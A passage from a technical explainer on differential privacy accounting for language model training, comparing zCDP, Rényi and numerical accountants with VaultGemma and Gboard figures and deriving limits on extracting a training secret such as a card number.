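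The remaining reduction to 2.0 comes from the attacker not knowing which steps included a particular sequence. In a step that includes it, the sequence's gradient can shift the sum by up to 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. An attacker who knew which four steps to examine would have strong evidence. But noise alone produces a shift that large, in the same direction, in about 5% of steps, or about 5,000 times during the run, so the four real shifts are hard to find.

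### Accountants that include sampling

Rényi accounting keeps the divergence at each order as a separate figure and does not try to fit a line through all of them. For Poisson sampling with Gaussian noise and whole-number orders, Steinke's chapter leads to an exact formula for one step:

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σₖ C(α, k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · qᵏ · e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)),

where k runs from 0 to α and C(α, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from α. The accountant computes this for a range of orders, multiplies each result by the number of steps, converts each total to ε, and keeps the smallest. Libraries such as TensorFlow Privacy work this way, and the moments accountant of 2016 was an early version of the method.

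With VaultGemma's settings and the estimate of 12.7 billion sequences, the total divergence is 0.012 at order 7, 18 at order 8, and more than 55,000 at order 9. By then, the lower bound from the previous argument dominates. Order 7 is the best whole-number choice and gives ε of about 3.4. Almost all of this comes from the conversion, which adds a term of roughly ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). That term would shrink at higher orders, but the jump in divergence after order 7 makes those orders unusable.

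Bun and colleagues proposed truncated concentrated privacy (tCDP), which keeps a single ρ but requires D_α ≤ ρα only for orders α between 1 and a second number, ω. zCDP is the case where ω is infinite. When a developer combines several procedures, the ρ values add and the smallest ω applies. Under tCDP, sampling a fraction q of the data does reduce ρ by a factor of about q², as long as ω is no more than about ln(1/q)/ρ. By the figures above, VaultGemma's run would satisfy tCDP with ρ = 0.002 and ω = 7.

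That description is compact, but the general theorems behind it leave constant factors unspecified. Steinke's explicit version has a factor of 10 and requires each step's ρ before sampling to be at most 1, but VaultGemma's is 1.32. Getting usable numbers would require computing each order separately anyway, as Rényi accounting does.

The third method works with the distribution of the privacy loss Z. The accountant puts the distribution for one step on a fine grid and computes the distribution of the sum over all steps. A Fourier transform turns this repeated summation into raising numbers to a power, so even 100,000 steps are manageable. For any ε, the accountant then computes δ as the average of 1 − e^(ε−Z) over all outcomes, counting those where Z is at most ε as zero. Steinke notes that such methods come arbitrarily close to the best possible figure. Google used one for VaultGemma.

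| Calculation for VaultGemma's noise | ε at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|
| zCDP over all 100,000 steps | 136,000 |
| zCDP, four appearances in a fixed order | 27 |
| Exact Gaussian formula, four appearances in a fixed order | 25 |
| Rényi accounting with random batches, whole-number orders | 3.4 |
| Numerical accounting with random batches (as reported) | 2.0 |

The numerical method is less convenient than zCDP for combining guarantees. Two ρ values can be added, but an equally tight combined guarantee for VaultGemma and another model requires VaultGemma's full privacy loss distribution, or the configuration from which to compute it, rather than just the published ε and δ.

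Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, but the chips that train large models need fixed shapes. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proposed truncated Poisson sampling in *Scalable DP-SGD*. This method fills small batches with dummy examples of zero weight and drops records at random from batches above a maximum size. Truncation increases δ by at most T(1 + e^ε) times the probability that a batch exceeds the maximum, where T is the number of steps.

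VaultGemma used this scheme. Its 2,048 chips each processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, so a batch could hold up to 524,288 sequences. The sampled batch size has a standard deviation of about 720, so a batch would have to be almost nine standard deviations above the mean to exceed that limit, which has a probability near 10⁻¹⁸ per step. Over the whole run, truncation would then add about 10⁻¹² to δ, a hundredth of the reported value. *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (Ganesh, 2025) has since given a new analysis for this case.

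### Correlated noise and keyboard models

zCDP remains the natural measure where developers cannot sample at random. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, is the best-documented case. Its language models learn by federated learning: phones compute updates from their own users' typing and send only the updates to a server. A phone is available only when it meets conditions such as charging on an unmetered network, so the server cannot draw phones uniformly, and a proof that assumes it does would not apply.

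Google instead used DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), which correlates the noise between rounds. In DP-SGD, each step adds fresh noise, and the model accumulates all of it. DP-FTRL arranges the rounds as the leaves of a binary tree, where each node holds the sum of the updates below it plus its own noise. The current model depends on the sum of all updates so far, which DP-FTRL gets by adding a few nodes. At any point in a run of 1,900 rounds, this takes at most ten nodes, so the sum contains at most ten portions of noise instead of up to 1,900.

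In return, each update affects more than one noisy sum. A phone that takes part once contributes to its own leaf and up to ten nodes above it. With Gboard's noise multiplier of 7, the phone's ρ is at most 11/(2 × 49), or about 0.11. Without sampling, independent noise would need a multiplier of about 2.1 to give the same ρ, but by the end of the run the accumulated noise would be more than four times as large as with the tree.

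The tree is one way of correlating noise. Matrix-factorisation methods generalize it by choosing a pattern of correlations that cancels as much noise as possible for the planned number of steps. All these methods use Gaussian noise and, without sampling, their proofs rely only on a limit on how often and how closely together a record may appear. Since ρ describes Gaussian noise exactly, reporting it loses no information.

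The first Gboard model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish next-word prediction, went into use in February 2022 with ρ = 0.81, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, then described more than twenty further models. Every round included at least 6,500 phones. Some of the next-word models show how much the guarantee depends on repeated participation:

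| Next-word model | Rounds | Most rounds per phone | Estimated phones (millions) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English, with secure aggregation | 1,360 | 2 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 1,900 | 3 | 4.21 | 0.35 |
| German | 930 | 4 | 3.24 | 0.48 |
| US English | 2,800 | 7 | 13 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 530 | 8 | 0.83 | 1.86 |

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many phones' updates. The new Spanish model improved on its predecessor's ρ of 0.81 mainly because a timer made each phone wait six days, rather than one, before rejoining training. In Portugal, training had fewer than a million phones to draw on, so each phone had to rejoin much sooner. For a second group of models, which re-rank candidate words during typing, Xu and colleagues reported both ρ, between 0.32 and 0.99, and ε, between 5.13 and 9.56 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

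A VaultGemma record is a single 1,024-token sequence, whereas a Gboard record is everything one phone contributes, so VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 is not necessarily a stronger guarantee than Gboard's. The keyboard models are also much smaller, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. By 2023 Google required differential privacy for all new Gboard language models.

Some newer methods combine correlated noise with random batches, so they again measure privacy with something other than ρ. *DP-λCGD* (2026) describes one that randomly assigns each record to one batch in each pass, and tests it on image classification. Earlier work computes the privacy level of such combinations by simulation. With amplification included, the best amount of correlation was smaller than the amount that minimizes the noise error alone.

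### Shuffled batches

Training software often samples data differently from the way the proofs assume. Ordinary training programs shuffle the dataset and go through it in batches of fixed size. Each record then appears exactly once per pass, so the batches are not independent. Because shuffling is hard to analyse, many developers of private models have shuffled their data but reported the ε for Poisson sampling. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) found this practice even among state-of-the-art implementations.

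*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the true guarantee can be substantially worse, and *Scalable DP-SGD* later extended the result to several passes. The proof uses a simple worst case in which the target record adds +1 to its batch's sum and every other record adds −1. With batches of fixed size b, every sum centres on −b except that of the target's batch, which centres on −b + 2. If the target's gradient is set to zero, its batch still stands out, at −b + 1, because the target occupies a place that another record would have filled. This helps the attacker find the right batch. Poisson sampling gives the attacker no such clue, since the other records enter a batch regardless of whether the target does.

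Chua and colleagues plot the gap for their own experiments, but their formulas also apply to VaultGemma's noise and δ. If Google had shuffled the data once and kept that order for four passes, the true ε would have been at least about 25. If it had reshuffled before each pass, ε would still have been at least about 11, which is the lower bound for a single pass. Reporting 2.0 for either run would have been too low by a factor of five to twelve in ε, and by far more in e^ε.

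A differential privacy guarantee applies to every dataset, so one counterexample is enough to invalidate the reported number. Ordinary text looks nothing like this worst case, and an attacker on a real shuffled model might gain much less. The guarantee is even less clear when a data loader shuffles only within a limited buffer, because a record's place in the file then influences when it appears.

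When ε is large, though, Poisson sampling can need more noise than shuffling, because a record may by chance enter more batches than expected. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves that over one pass, both schemes have the same worst-case lower bound, up to a constant factor, on the noise needed for strong privacy. That result concerns the attacker's overall error rates, so the two schemes can still differ widely in ε at a δ as small as 10⁻¹⁰.

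A developer who has already trained with shuffled batches can still state a proven guarantee. Shuffling never gives weaker privacy than a fixed order, so E passes satisfy zCDP with ρ = E/(2σ²), or ρ = 5.3 for four passes at VaultGemma's noise level. Chua and colleagues found that the known amplification bounds for shuffling were often no better than this fixed-order figure. There is little reason to accept the fixed-order guarantee for new runs, because in their experiments on 46 million records of advertising data, models trained with Poisson batches performed about as well as those trained with shuffled batches at the same noise level.

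Poisson sampling leaves some records out entirely, about 1.7% of them when the average is four appearances. Random allocation avoids this by using each record in exactly k steps, chosen at random. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) calls it the leading candidate to replace Poisson sampling. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) reports that, under the most accurate analysis, random allocation has slightly better privacy guarantees than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings with Gaussian noise. Random allocation also lowers ρ, because a record can no longer enter every batch. With k appearances, ρ is k/(2σ²). For four appearances at VaultGemma's noise level, that is 5.3, compared with 132,000 under Poisson sampling. A fixed order gives the same ρ, so zCDP still doesn't account for the privacy gained by hiding which k steps include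 the record.

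## From accumulated loss to a limit on extraction

The total ρ of a training run limits how much the document with the card number can change the distribution of finished models. The probability that an attacker recovers the number also depends on how hard the number is to guess without any model. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, combined these two quantities in one formula that holds for every attack.

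### The reconstruction game

The formula limits an attacker's success in a game against the developer. For the card number, the game runs as follows:

1. The developer has a dataset that is complete except for one document. The attacker knows everything in it.
2. A random draw picks the secret s that belongs in the missing document. Here, all 10¹⁶ possible card numbers are equally likely. The attacker knows these probabilities but not the result of the draw.
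3. The developer adds the document containing s, trains a model with fresh noise and releases it.
4. The attacker, who also knows the training method and its settings, inspects the model and names a guess.
5. The attacker wins if the guess is close enough to s under a rule fixed beforehand. For now, only an exact match counts.

The analysis assumes an attacker who knows every training record except the secret one. No real attacker knows this much about a large training set, but the assumption simplifies the analysis because only the secret and the randomness of training remain unknown. A limit on this attacker's success also applies to any attacker who knows less. An attacker who knows all the other records can succeed when training adds no noise. Balle and colleagues recovered recognizable training images from small image classifiers, although their attack failed when the attacker did not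 know the model's initial parameters.

The rule in step 5 determines what the secret is. In their example, a license plate recovered from a photograph of a car can violate someone's privacy even if the rest of the reconstruction is wrong. For the document with the card number, the rule depends only on the sixteen digits.

The baseline κ is the highest probability of winning without seeing the model:

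κ = max over all guesses g of Pr[s is close enough to g].

When all card numbers are equally likely, κ is 10⁻¹⁶. Real card numbers are somewhat easier to guess because the first digits identify the issuer, and anything else the attacker knows about the number raises κ further.

### Deriving the limit

In a control game, the developer leaves the document out of the training data. The random draw still picks a secret s, but the model contains no information about s, so no attack can win with probability above κ. The remaining task is to limit how much higher an attack's probability of winning can be in the real game.

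For a given secret and a given model, let L be how many times likelier that model is in the real game than in the control game. This is the exponential of the privacy loss. Let W be 1 if the attacker wins and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the control game, which E₀ denotes, and weighting each outcome by L gives the success rate in the real game:

Pr[win] = E₀[W · L].

If wins and large values of L were unrelated, this would simply be the probability of winning the control game. But a good attack wins mainly when L is large. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, allows for the worst such overlap. For any α above 1,

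E₀[W · L] ≤ E₀[W^(α/(α−1))]^((α−1)/α) · E₀[L^α]^(1/α).

Raising W to a power changes nothing, because W is either 0 or 1. The first factor is therefore at most κ^((α−1)/α). The average of L^α over models trained without the document is the quantity inside the Rényi divergence of order α, so ρ-zCDP keeps it to at most e^((α−1)αρ). The second factor is then at most e^((α−1)ρ), and the product is

Pr[win] ≤ (κ · e^(ρα))^((α−1)/α).

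The formula allows training to raise the baseline by a factor of e^(ρα), which grows with α. The exponent (α−1)/α accounts for rare large losses. Because it is less than 1, it raises the limit, and its effect is greatest when α is small. For the card number and ρ = 0.2, order 2 gives a limit of about 10⁻⁸ and order 100 gives about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The order that gives the lowest limit lies between them.

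To find it, take the logarithm of the limit:

ρα + ln(1/κ)/α − ρ − ln(1/κ).

The first term rises with α and the second falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at α = √(ln(1/κ)/ρ). Substituting this value gives the limit that Balle and colleagues state for zCDP:

Pr[win] ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²).

ln(1/κ) measures how unpredictable the secret is, and ρ measures how much training can reveal. When ρ = 0, the model reveals nothing, so the limit equals κ. As ρ approaches ln(1/κ), the limit approaches 1. Beyond that point the best order would be below 1, but the derivation requires an order above 1, so the formula no longer restricts the attacker.

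This derivation applies Hölder's inequality once to the whole game, whereas Balle and colleagues apply it for each model and then average. They also compare the real training run with one in which another fixed record replaces the document, which requires the replace-one value of ρ. Comparing it with a run that leaves the document out works equally well, so the add/remove value of 0.2 is enough. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) likewise use ρ = T/(2σ²) in their limit for T full-batch steps. The replace-one value of 0.8 would also give a valid limit, but one about 125 times as high.

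### The limit for the card number

For a baseline of 10⁻¹⁶, ln(1/κ) is 36.8 and its square root is 6.07. The square root of 0.2 is 0.45. The difference is 5.62, its square is 31.6, and the limit is e^(−31.6), or about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴. The example run may therefore raise the attacker's chance by a factor of up to 190, to at most about one in 54 trillion.

Even a much larger ρ leaves substantial protection for a secret this hard to guess. At ρ = 10, the simple conversion gives an ε of about 33.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶, far above what developers usually aim for, but the attacker's chance is still at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴. With σ = 50, a developer would need 50,000 full-batch steps to reach that ρ. To keep the attacker's chance to at most one in a million, the run would have to stop after about 27,700 steps. After about 184,000 steps, the bound would no longer limit the attacker's chance.

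The final formula is useless for a run such as VaultGemma's, where random batches leave ρ at about 132,000. But the inequality before the choice of α needs the divergence at only one order. By the estimate in the previous section, VaultGemma's total divergence at order 7 is 0.012. For a card number that occurs in a single training sequence, the limit is then

(10⁻¹⁶ · e^0.012)^(6/7) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁴,

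almost the same as for the example run. A developer who uses random batches can therefore still obtain an extraction limit from a Rényi accountant.

### More than one guess

A model can produce many candidate numbers, and an attacker may be able to try them all. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) analyses a game that allows this. The attacker may prompt the model any number of times, choose each prompt based on earlier replies, and pick tokens by any decoding rule. The attacker then submits a list of at most m candidates and wins if the secret is on it.

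Only the length of the candidate list matters, because prompting is post-processing and cannot add to what the model reveals. Checking the candidates, however, requires a source outside the model that can confirm the answer. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Stock, Shilov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a guessed phone number, which the attacker has to dial before it is useful. With a card number, each check might be an attempted payment.

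The baseline κ for a list of m guesses is the combined probability of the m most likely secrets. It is at most m · 2^(−H), where the min-entropy H is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely secret. Sixteen random digits have a min-entropy of 53.2 bits. A million guesses raise κ from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰, and the limit at ρ = 0.2 rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁹. This is tighter than multiplying the limit for one guess by a million, because the formula treats the whole list as one attack. Multiplying would give 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, about three times as much.

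The attack must not use the secret itself. Someone who already knows the number could ask the model to repeat it, and the correct reply would prove nothing about the training data. A tester who has planted the number may use it to check the final list, but not to write the prompts.

### Near-verbatim matches

The same formula covers approximate recovery. Counting near matches as successes makes guessing easier even without the model, so it raises κ but leaves ρ unchanged.

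Suppose a guess counts as correct if at most one of the sixteen digits is wrong. Each guess covers 145 numbers: itself and the 144 that differ from it in one digit. The baseline rises to 1.45 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the limit at ρ = 0.2 rises to about 1.9 × 10⁻¹², a hundred times the limit for an exact match. Guessing a list of 145 different numbers, one of which must match exactly, has the same baseline and therefore the same limit. If up to two digits can be wrong, each guess covers 9,865 numbers and the limit is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹.

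The number of near matches grows quickly with passage length. In their work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues calculate that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than 10¹² variants with at most two tokens replaced. They count the outputs close to one target, while κ depends on the possible secrets close to one guess. For equally likely strings, the two counts are the same because replacing tokens is symmetric. If all 50 tokens were random, allowing up to two replacements would raise κ from about 10⁻²²⁵ to 10⁻²¹³, which makes no practical difference.

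Ordinary text is far more predictable, so a rule that tolerates some wrong tokens can let an attacker win without knowing any of the missing ones. Suppose the attacker knows all of a 50-token passage from a standard contract except two tokens, part of a name and part of an amount. If the rule forgives any two wrong tokens, the attacker wins whatever it guesses for those two. The baseline is then 1, and the formula gives no protection. Applying the rule only to the unknown tokens gives a meaningful κ.

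### How much the formula overstates the risk

Hölder's inequality allows for successful extractions to coincide with large privacy losses in a way that may not occur in any real training run. A more direct argument avoids this by treating extraction as a statistical test.

Suppose a membership inference test returns "yes" with probability a when the document was not in the training data. Let f(a) be the smallest possible probability that such a test returns "no" when the document was in it. The probability of a correct "yes" is then at most 1 − f(a). The function f describes the privacy of the training procedure completely, while ρ or a single pair (ε, δ) only summarizes it.

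For each possible secret s, the question "is s on the attacker's list?" is such a test. Without the document in the training data, the probability of "yes", averaged over all secrets, is at most κ. With the document, each secret has its own limit 1 − f(a). The curve 1 − f is concave, so the average of these limits is no higher than the curve at the average a. The attacker's success is therefore at most

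1 − f(κ).

*Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) derives this limit for a single guess and works it out for Gaussian noise. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same expression covers other attacks on a record, such as inferring one of its attributes. Che and colleagues prove the limit for adaptive prompting with a list.

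With full batches and Gaussian noise, the whole run reduces to one number, just as a single step does. Measured in standard deviations of its noise, this number centres on 0 without the document and on at most √T/σ with it. That shift equals √(2ρ), or 0.63 in the example run. The best test answers "yes" when the number exceeds a threshold. To answer "yes" with probability only 10⁻¹⁶ when the document is absent, the threshold has to be 8.22 standard deviations above the centre. Including the document moves the centre 0.63 closer and leaves a distance of 7.59, which a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. In general, the limit is

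Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √(2ρ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

| ρ | Full-batch steps at σ = 50 | Limit from ρ alone | Limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 | 5,000 | 6.9 × 10⁻¹² | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 25,000 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 50,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

For the card number, using the simpler formula makes little difference. The gap matters more when the limit is larger. With ten equally likely candidates and ρ = 0.2, the limit from ρ alone is 32%, compared with 26% for Gaussian noise. Such differences can affect a model's accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short texts, and required that the model raise an attacker's chance of success by at most 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline. Calculating the noise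 from f instead of from Rényi divergences allowed them to add less of it, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

#### Can an attack reach the limit?

Hayes and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. Their attacker had ten candidate images, one of which was in the training data, and saw the noisy gradient from every step. The attack subtracts the contributions of the known records and picks the candidate whose gradients best match what remains. At ε values of 1, 10 and 100, its success rate was very close to the sharper limit, while the older Rényi formula gave no useful limit at 10 or 100. The gap between the attack's success rate and the limit widened when they combined a large ε with many more candidates.

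That attacker observes the entire training process. Earlier in the same paper, when ε was large, attacks on the finished model reconstructed images far less accurately than attacks on the gradients. The close match therefore supports the limit as a description of what the training steps together reveal, but it is weaker evidence about what a chatbot user could extract.

Che and colleagues construct a procedure that reaches the limit 1 − f(κ), so no proof could lower it for every procedure with the same f. For the card number, the procedure checks whether the dataset contains exactly one document of the relevant kind. If so, it publishes that document's card number with probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. In all other cases it publishes a random 16-digit number. An attacker who submits the published number wins exactly as often as the Gaussian limit allows. The privacy loss stays finite because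 the random choice could have produced the same number. The construction works whenever the baseline is m/N, for a list of m candidates out of N equally likely secrets.

This also shows that the zCDP formula has little room for improvement here. The procedure's f is at least as good as that of Gaussian noise with ρ = 0.2, so its ρ is at most 0.2. Any limit computed from ρ alone must therefore hold for this procedure too, and cannot be below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The formula gives 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴. The procedure does not train a model, and no developer would use it. A real language model may leak far less, but proving that would require more information about the training than f or ρ contains.

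Che and colleagues also use the result to find which secrets a given amount of noise protects. The noise in the example run keeps the success rate at or below one in a million for every secret whose baseline is at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 28 million. A secret made of random digits needs at least eight digits to meet this condition. For any secret with a higher baseline, some procedure with the same guarantee exceeds the one-in-a-million limit.

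The replace-one convention allows lower limits for the same f. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, obtain limits well below 1 − f(κ) for attacks on a single record, and their method also covers attacks on several records at once. These limits don't contradict the construction, because its guarantee covers only adding or removing the document. Replace-one also requires that two documents with different card numbers lead to similar results. But the example run's ρ is four times as high under replace-one, so the lower curve may not give a lower limit for that run.

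#### When ρ is large

The formula stops restricting the attacker once ρ reaches ln(1/κ), but extraction does not necessarily become possible at that point. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) investigates this for records made of d numbers, such as the pixels of an image. Under ρ-zCDP, the result of training carries at most ρ nats of information about an unknown record (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the record's values vary independently, an attacker needs information roughly proportional to d to reconstruct them accurately. Accurate reconstruction is therefore impossible when ρ is far below d.

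They also found an attack that succeeds when ρ is far above d, for linear regression with noise added to the finished parameters. Without that noise, the gradients of all the records and of the regularization term sum to zero at the solution. The attacker adds up the known terms, and the remainder points in the direction of the missing record. With enough noise, it no longer does. If the records lie in an s-dimensional subspace, the transition occurs near ρ = s instead, so it depends on how much the attacker does not know rather than on the size of the record.

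The card number has 36.8 nats (53 bits) of uncertainty, and the example run can reveal at most 0.2 nats (0.3 bits) on average. The results for linear regression suggest that comparing ρ with the secret's unpredictability is the right approach. They don't provide an attack on language models, whose training generally doesn't end at a point where the gradients cancel exactly.

### An average over secrets and training runs

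The limit of 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ applies to the probability of extraction averaged over the possible secrets in the document and the randomness in training. The probability for a particular card number or a particular trained model can differ from this average.

An attacker who always guesses 1234 5678 9012 3456 without looking at the model wins with probability 10⁻¹⁶ on average, but always wins against a customer who happens to have that number. No training method could prevent this, because the attacker did not get the number from the model.

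Stock and colleagues give a version of the limit for one fixed secret. Let p₀ be the probability that a given attack outputs this secret after training without it, and p₁ the probability after training with it. The Rényi inequality holds with p₀ in place of κ:

p₁ ≤ (p₀ · e^(ρα))^((α−1)/α).

For the attacker with the fixed guess, p₀ and p₁ are both 1 for one customer and 0 for everyone else. This version removes the average over secrets, but the developer then needs a value of p₀ for the particular attack.

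Longer secrets are also safer. At ρ = 0.2, training can multiply the probability of a random four-digit PIN by at most 12.4, which reduces the attacker's uncertainty from 13.3 bits to 9.7 at most. For the card number, the factor can reach 187, but the uncertainty falls only from 53.2 bits to 45.6. Stock and colleagues prove that the possible leakage in bits grows more slowly than the length of the secret, so a longer secret loses a smaller share of its protection.

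The average over training runs remains in both versions. With δ = 0, a developer could do without it. Swanberg and colleagues prove that under ε-differential privacy, the attacker's guess is correct with probability at most

e^ε · κ / (1 + (e^ε − 1) · κ)

for every finished model that could result, when only the secret is random. DP-SGD cannot offer this, because Gaussian noise has no largest possible privacy loss. In a few runs, the noise happens to point in a direction that makes the model much stronger evidence about the secret than usual. Balle and colleagues note that a guarantee for every result is therefore out of reach under Rényi-type definitions.

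The average does limit how common such runs can be. Suppose a run is bad if its model gives the attacker at least a 1% chance of naming the card number correctly. If bad runs have probability b, they contribute at least 0.01 · b to the average success rate. That rate is at most 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴, so b is at most 1.9 × 10⁻¹², or about two in a trillion.

This figure applies before training starts. Like ε, ρ does not indicate whether a finished model came from a typical run or a bad one. If the model prints the customer's card number in reply to a prompt, the developer cannot use ρ = 0.2 to argue that the number is safe.

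## Comparison with the example-level (ε, δ) guarantee

"Example-level" describes the record that a guarantee hides, while zCDP is a way of measuring privacy loss, so the two are not competing kinds of protection. They look that way because most developers of privately trained models publish an example-level (ε, δ) guarantee and no ρ. *Attaxonomy*, a classification of privacy attacks by Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), treats the choice of record as a separate feature, which can be one event, one person or a whole group. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, by Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), likewise defines both (ε, δ)-differential privacy and zCDP for any kind of neighbouring datasets.

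The ρ of 0.2 in the example run is therefore also an example-level guarantee, with one document as the example, while Gboard's ρ covers everything that one phone contributes. A fair comparison of ρ with (ε, δ) has to use the same training run and the same definition of a record. For the example run, the guarantee is ρ = 0.2 in one measure and ε = 3.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ in the other.

### The limit from a single pair

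The definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy leads to a limit on extraction in two steps. Fix one possible card number s, and let S be the set of models from which the attack would name s. Then

Pr[attack names s, trained with s] ≤ e^ε · Pr[attack names s, trained without the document] + δ.

Now average both sides over all possible card numbers. The left side becomes the attacker's success rate. On the right, the model contains no information about the secret, so the average probability of naming it is at most the baseline κ. This gives

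Pr[win] ≤ e^ε · κ + δ.

Che and colleagues prove the same limit for their game with a list of guesses.

For the example run, e^ε is about 34, so the first term is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The second term, δ, is 10⁻⁶, so the limit is about one in a million. The limit from ρ for the same run is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴, about 50 million times lower. The whole gap comes from δ, since the first term alone is smaller than the limit from ρ.

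No proof that starts from the (ε, δ) pair alone could close this gap, because the procedure described earlier, which publishes a record in full with probability one in a million, also satisfies the pair. That procedure reveals the secret number with the same probability however long the number is. If the document contained 32 random digits instead of 16, the limit from the pair would still be 10⁻⁶, while the limit from ρ would fall to about 2 × 10⁻²⁹.

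### The full curve of pairs

The run satisfies many other (ε, δ) pairs, and any of them gives a valid limit. The following table uses the simple conversion from ρ = 0.2.

| δ | ε | e^ε · κ | Limit for the card number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.52 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.27 | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.90 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.46 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
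| 10⁻¹⁸ | 5.96 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The best extraction limit that any (ε, δ) pair gives is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, close to the 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ from ρ. That pair has an ε larger than 3.5, so a developer who picks the pair with the smallest ε gets a much worse limit.

The small remaining difference comes from the conversion. On the exact curve for Gaussian noise, the best (ε, δ) pair for the card number is about ε = 5.0 and δ = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which gives a limit of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, equal to the limit 1 − f(κ) from the hypothesis-testing argument. Gomez and colleagues explain that one can compute the complete curve of pairs from the function f, and vice versa.

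A reader cannot recover the curve from a single published (ε, δ) pair. Gomez and colleagues show that, for every pair with a positive δ, some procedure satisfies the pair but has no finite Gaussian guarantee. Computing the curve requires the training run's configuration, which Google published for VaultGemma.

Two runs with the same (ε, δ) pair can also protect a record differently. Hayes and colleagues compared 100-step runs that used different fractions of the data per batch, with the noise tuned so that each run satisfied ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With 1% of the data per batch, the upper limit on the success rate of an attacker with ten candidate images was about 20%, and the actual attack succeeded about 15% of the time. With 99% of the data per batch, the figures were 35% and 32%. According to *Beyond the Calibration Point* (2024), developers miss such differences when they compare procedures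 by a single pair.

Comparing values of ε computed at different δ is even less reliable. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The corresponding values of ρ, about 0.79 and 0.86, are in the right order.

#### When the secret is easy to guess

With a short list of candidates, δ hardly matters, but e^ε can make the limit from a single pair useless. For ten equally likely candidates and ε = 3.5, e^ε · κ is about 3.3, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit a probability. The definition also applies in the other direction, where it implies that the attacker's failure rate is at least e^(−ε) · (1 − κ − δ). For the example run, this caps the success rate at 97%, far above the 32% cap from ρ.

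Gomez and colleagues report a similar gap for an image classifier trained for 2,000 steps on random batches of a third of the data. At a false positive rate of 10%, a membership test on this model can have a true positive rate of at most 61%. The (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone gives a limit of 99.95%. Kulynych and colleagues compare three calculations for the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, which satisfy ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under the standard analysis of the pair, the release could raise an attacker's chance of inferring a personal attribute by more than 99 percentage points. Using Rényi divergences lowers this limit to 73 points, and using the full curve lowers it to 52.

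Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing a different single number, μ, from Gaussian differential privacy. μ is the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves that are at least as easy to tell apart as the results of training with and without the record. For full batches, μ is the shift of √(2ρ) from the previous section. For random batches, a privacy accountant can compute the smallest valid μ numerically.

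They also measure how much each summary loses, as the distance the exact curve f must shift to come down to the curve the summary implies. For the image classifier, the loss is 0.1% with μ, 21.7% with a single pair and 21.8% with ρ. By this measure, ρ has no advantage over a pair once the batches are random. However, the loss is measured in percentage points, so changing a card number's limit from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁴ barely affects it. Their rule of thumb is that μ describes a run accurately if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's multiplier of 0.61 is below that range.

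### Why a large ε can still prevent extraction

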